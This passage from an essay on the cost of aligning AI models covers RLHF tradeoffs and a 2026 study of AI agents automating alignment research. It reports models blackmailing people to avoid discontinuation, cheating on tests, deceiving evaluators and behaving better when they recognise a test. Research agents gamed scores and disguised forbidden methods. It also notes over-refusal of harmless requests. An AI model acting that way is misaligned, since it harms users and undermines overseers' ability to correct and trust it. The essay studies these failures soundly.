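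If using these tools tripled the time per comparison, the price of each comparison would rise from $4.69 to $14.06, and the developer would still get more than twice as much improvement per dollar than without them. The factor of eight is rough, because the unaided gain was smaller than the variation between batches of data. The experiment tested reward models on benchmarks, so it doesn't show that people can judge work beyond their own understanding.

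In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, who now works at Anthropic, says his colleagues spent much of 2025 on overseeing hard tasks without clear right answers and made little progress. They don't know why, but their best guess is that the tasks they have labels for don't benefit from reasoning.

### When the current methods stop working

In an earlier essay on alignment taxes, Leike warns that at some point more capable models "can't be aligned with the same techniques". A developer that has made its RLHF process fast and cheap may therefore have to replace it. That process saved money largely by reusing data and code, some of which would lose their value.

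In one case he considers, each generation of AI needs a fixed amount of new alignment research, so the cost recurs. A 1,000% tax was affordable in his example of automated research, but if the tax grew tenfold by the next generation, the research would cost 101% as much as developing the model. In the other case, a single solution works for all later systems, so the efficiency of the research matters much less, provided humanity can raise enough money for it in time.

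Evidence from early 2026 supports both optimism and caution. Leike reports that several models trained with extensive reinforcement learning misbehaved. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record levels of deception, most of which Anthropic corrected before release. Most of the early models he discusses would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued.

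Anthropic then made simple changes to stop blackmail and similar behaviour, adding some supervised examples, some reinforcement-learning prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. One researcher did most of the work. Leike says the behaviour fell to essentially zero in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

This is good evidence that a known problem can be cheap to fix, but it doesn't show how much it costs to find the problem. The results also come from the developer's own tests, in which an AI agent tries to provoke bad behaviour and another model judges the result. Leike calls this method very imperfect. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than elsewhere. Anthropic found a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, and removed that dataset.

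Later models still caused trouble, as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If a new model fails half as often but each failure does four times as much harm, the expected harm doubles. A developer then has to spend more to keep the risk from rising.

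Leike remains optimistic because he thinks people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. In his view, they need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. That model could then work on aligning its successors. In an informal poll around November 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. For a team of 40 people at $400,000 each, that values the tools at $1.6 million to $4 million a year.

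### Automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested part of Leike's plan. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten problems, including deception, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) and sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents tried to fix small open models, mostly with 2 to 4 billion parameters, as follows:

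1. An agent reads earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method.
2. A monitoring model checks the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy a stronger model.
3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip.
4. A separate program scores the model on three to five safety tests and rejects it if its general abilities have clearly declined.
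5. The agent sees the score and tries again, for up to 48 hours.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents for 48 hours cost $960. If they tried 150 methods, training took 75 GPU-hours, or $150 at the earlier rate of $2 per GPU-hour. The total is about $1,100 per problem and $11,000 for all ten. This excludes scoring and monitoring, the researchers' salaries and the work of building the tests.

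For comparison, 28 safety researchers recruited through Surge AI proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems. They earned $150 an hour and had up to eight hours per idea, so the ideas cost at most $36,000. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours.

That comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from about 150 attempts while the people never saw a score. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20%, but Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human idea at 20%. Much of the difference between 85% and 20% therefore comes from comparing the agents' best work with people's average work. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

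The agents also worked on a commercial model, with Claude Sonnet 5 given about 60 hours to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. The examples came from simple templates and public datasets, so they cost very little. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. If that refers to the number of examples, the production procedure uses about 36 million.

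This doesn't mean Anthropic could replace its full procedure with 2,400 examples. The early version had already learned from some alignment data, and Sonnet 5 optimised directly for the audit that produced the score. Chen and colleagues did not publish what it cost to train and audit more than 50 versions of such a large model. They also did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

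Two experiments on mid-sized open models give a better idea of how the cost grows. Twelve agents, each with eight H100 chips, spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. The chips would cost $32,000 at $2 an hour each, and the agents about $8,000. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the agents produced the best acceptable version 80 hours before the end, so nearly half of the $40,000 brought no further improvement.

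Better safety scores came only with reduced usefulness. The best acceptable version of the 32-billion-parameter GLM-4 scored 21.6 on a scale where 100 means perfect behaviour in all ten categories. Another version scored 48.0 but refused harmless requests too often. The alignment tax can therefore be negative for the first improvements and become positive as a developer asks for more safety.

### The price of a trustworthy test

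The agents were cheap because people had already decided what to measure. When a team of agents worked with only one test of prompt injection, it closed 71% of the gap on that test. It closed only 2% of the gap on a second test, and on a third the model got worse, widening the gap by 12%. A developer needs several good tests for each problem. Chen and colleagues say the developer must also revise these tests as models improve, but they don't give a price for this work.

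The study's first title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, which fits the evidence better. An agent can't improve a score for a problem that nobody has found yet. Some failures may also appear only during tasks that last days, so each attempt to fix them would take much longer than 30 minutes.

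The agents themselves need supervision. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In others it imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden method. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where they often described what they were doing, but Anthropic warns that monitoring this way may not work with future models.

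*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated alignment research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. The developer would then release a misaligned model while believing it was aligned.

Running more agents may not solve this. A commenter on Leike's 2026 post argues that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same ones. An independent check would need different models or human experts. If an expert paid $100 an hour, plus 50% overhead, needs eight hours to check each method, checking all 1,601 of the agents' methods would cost $1.9 million, about 170 times as much as producing them.
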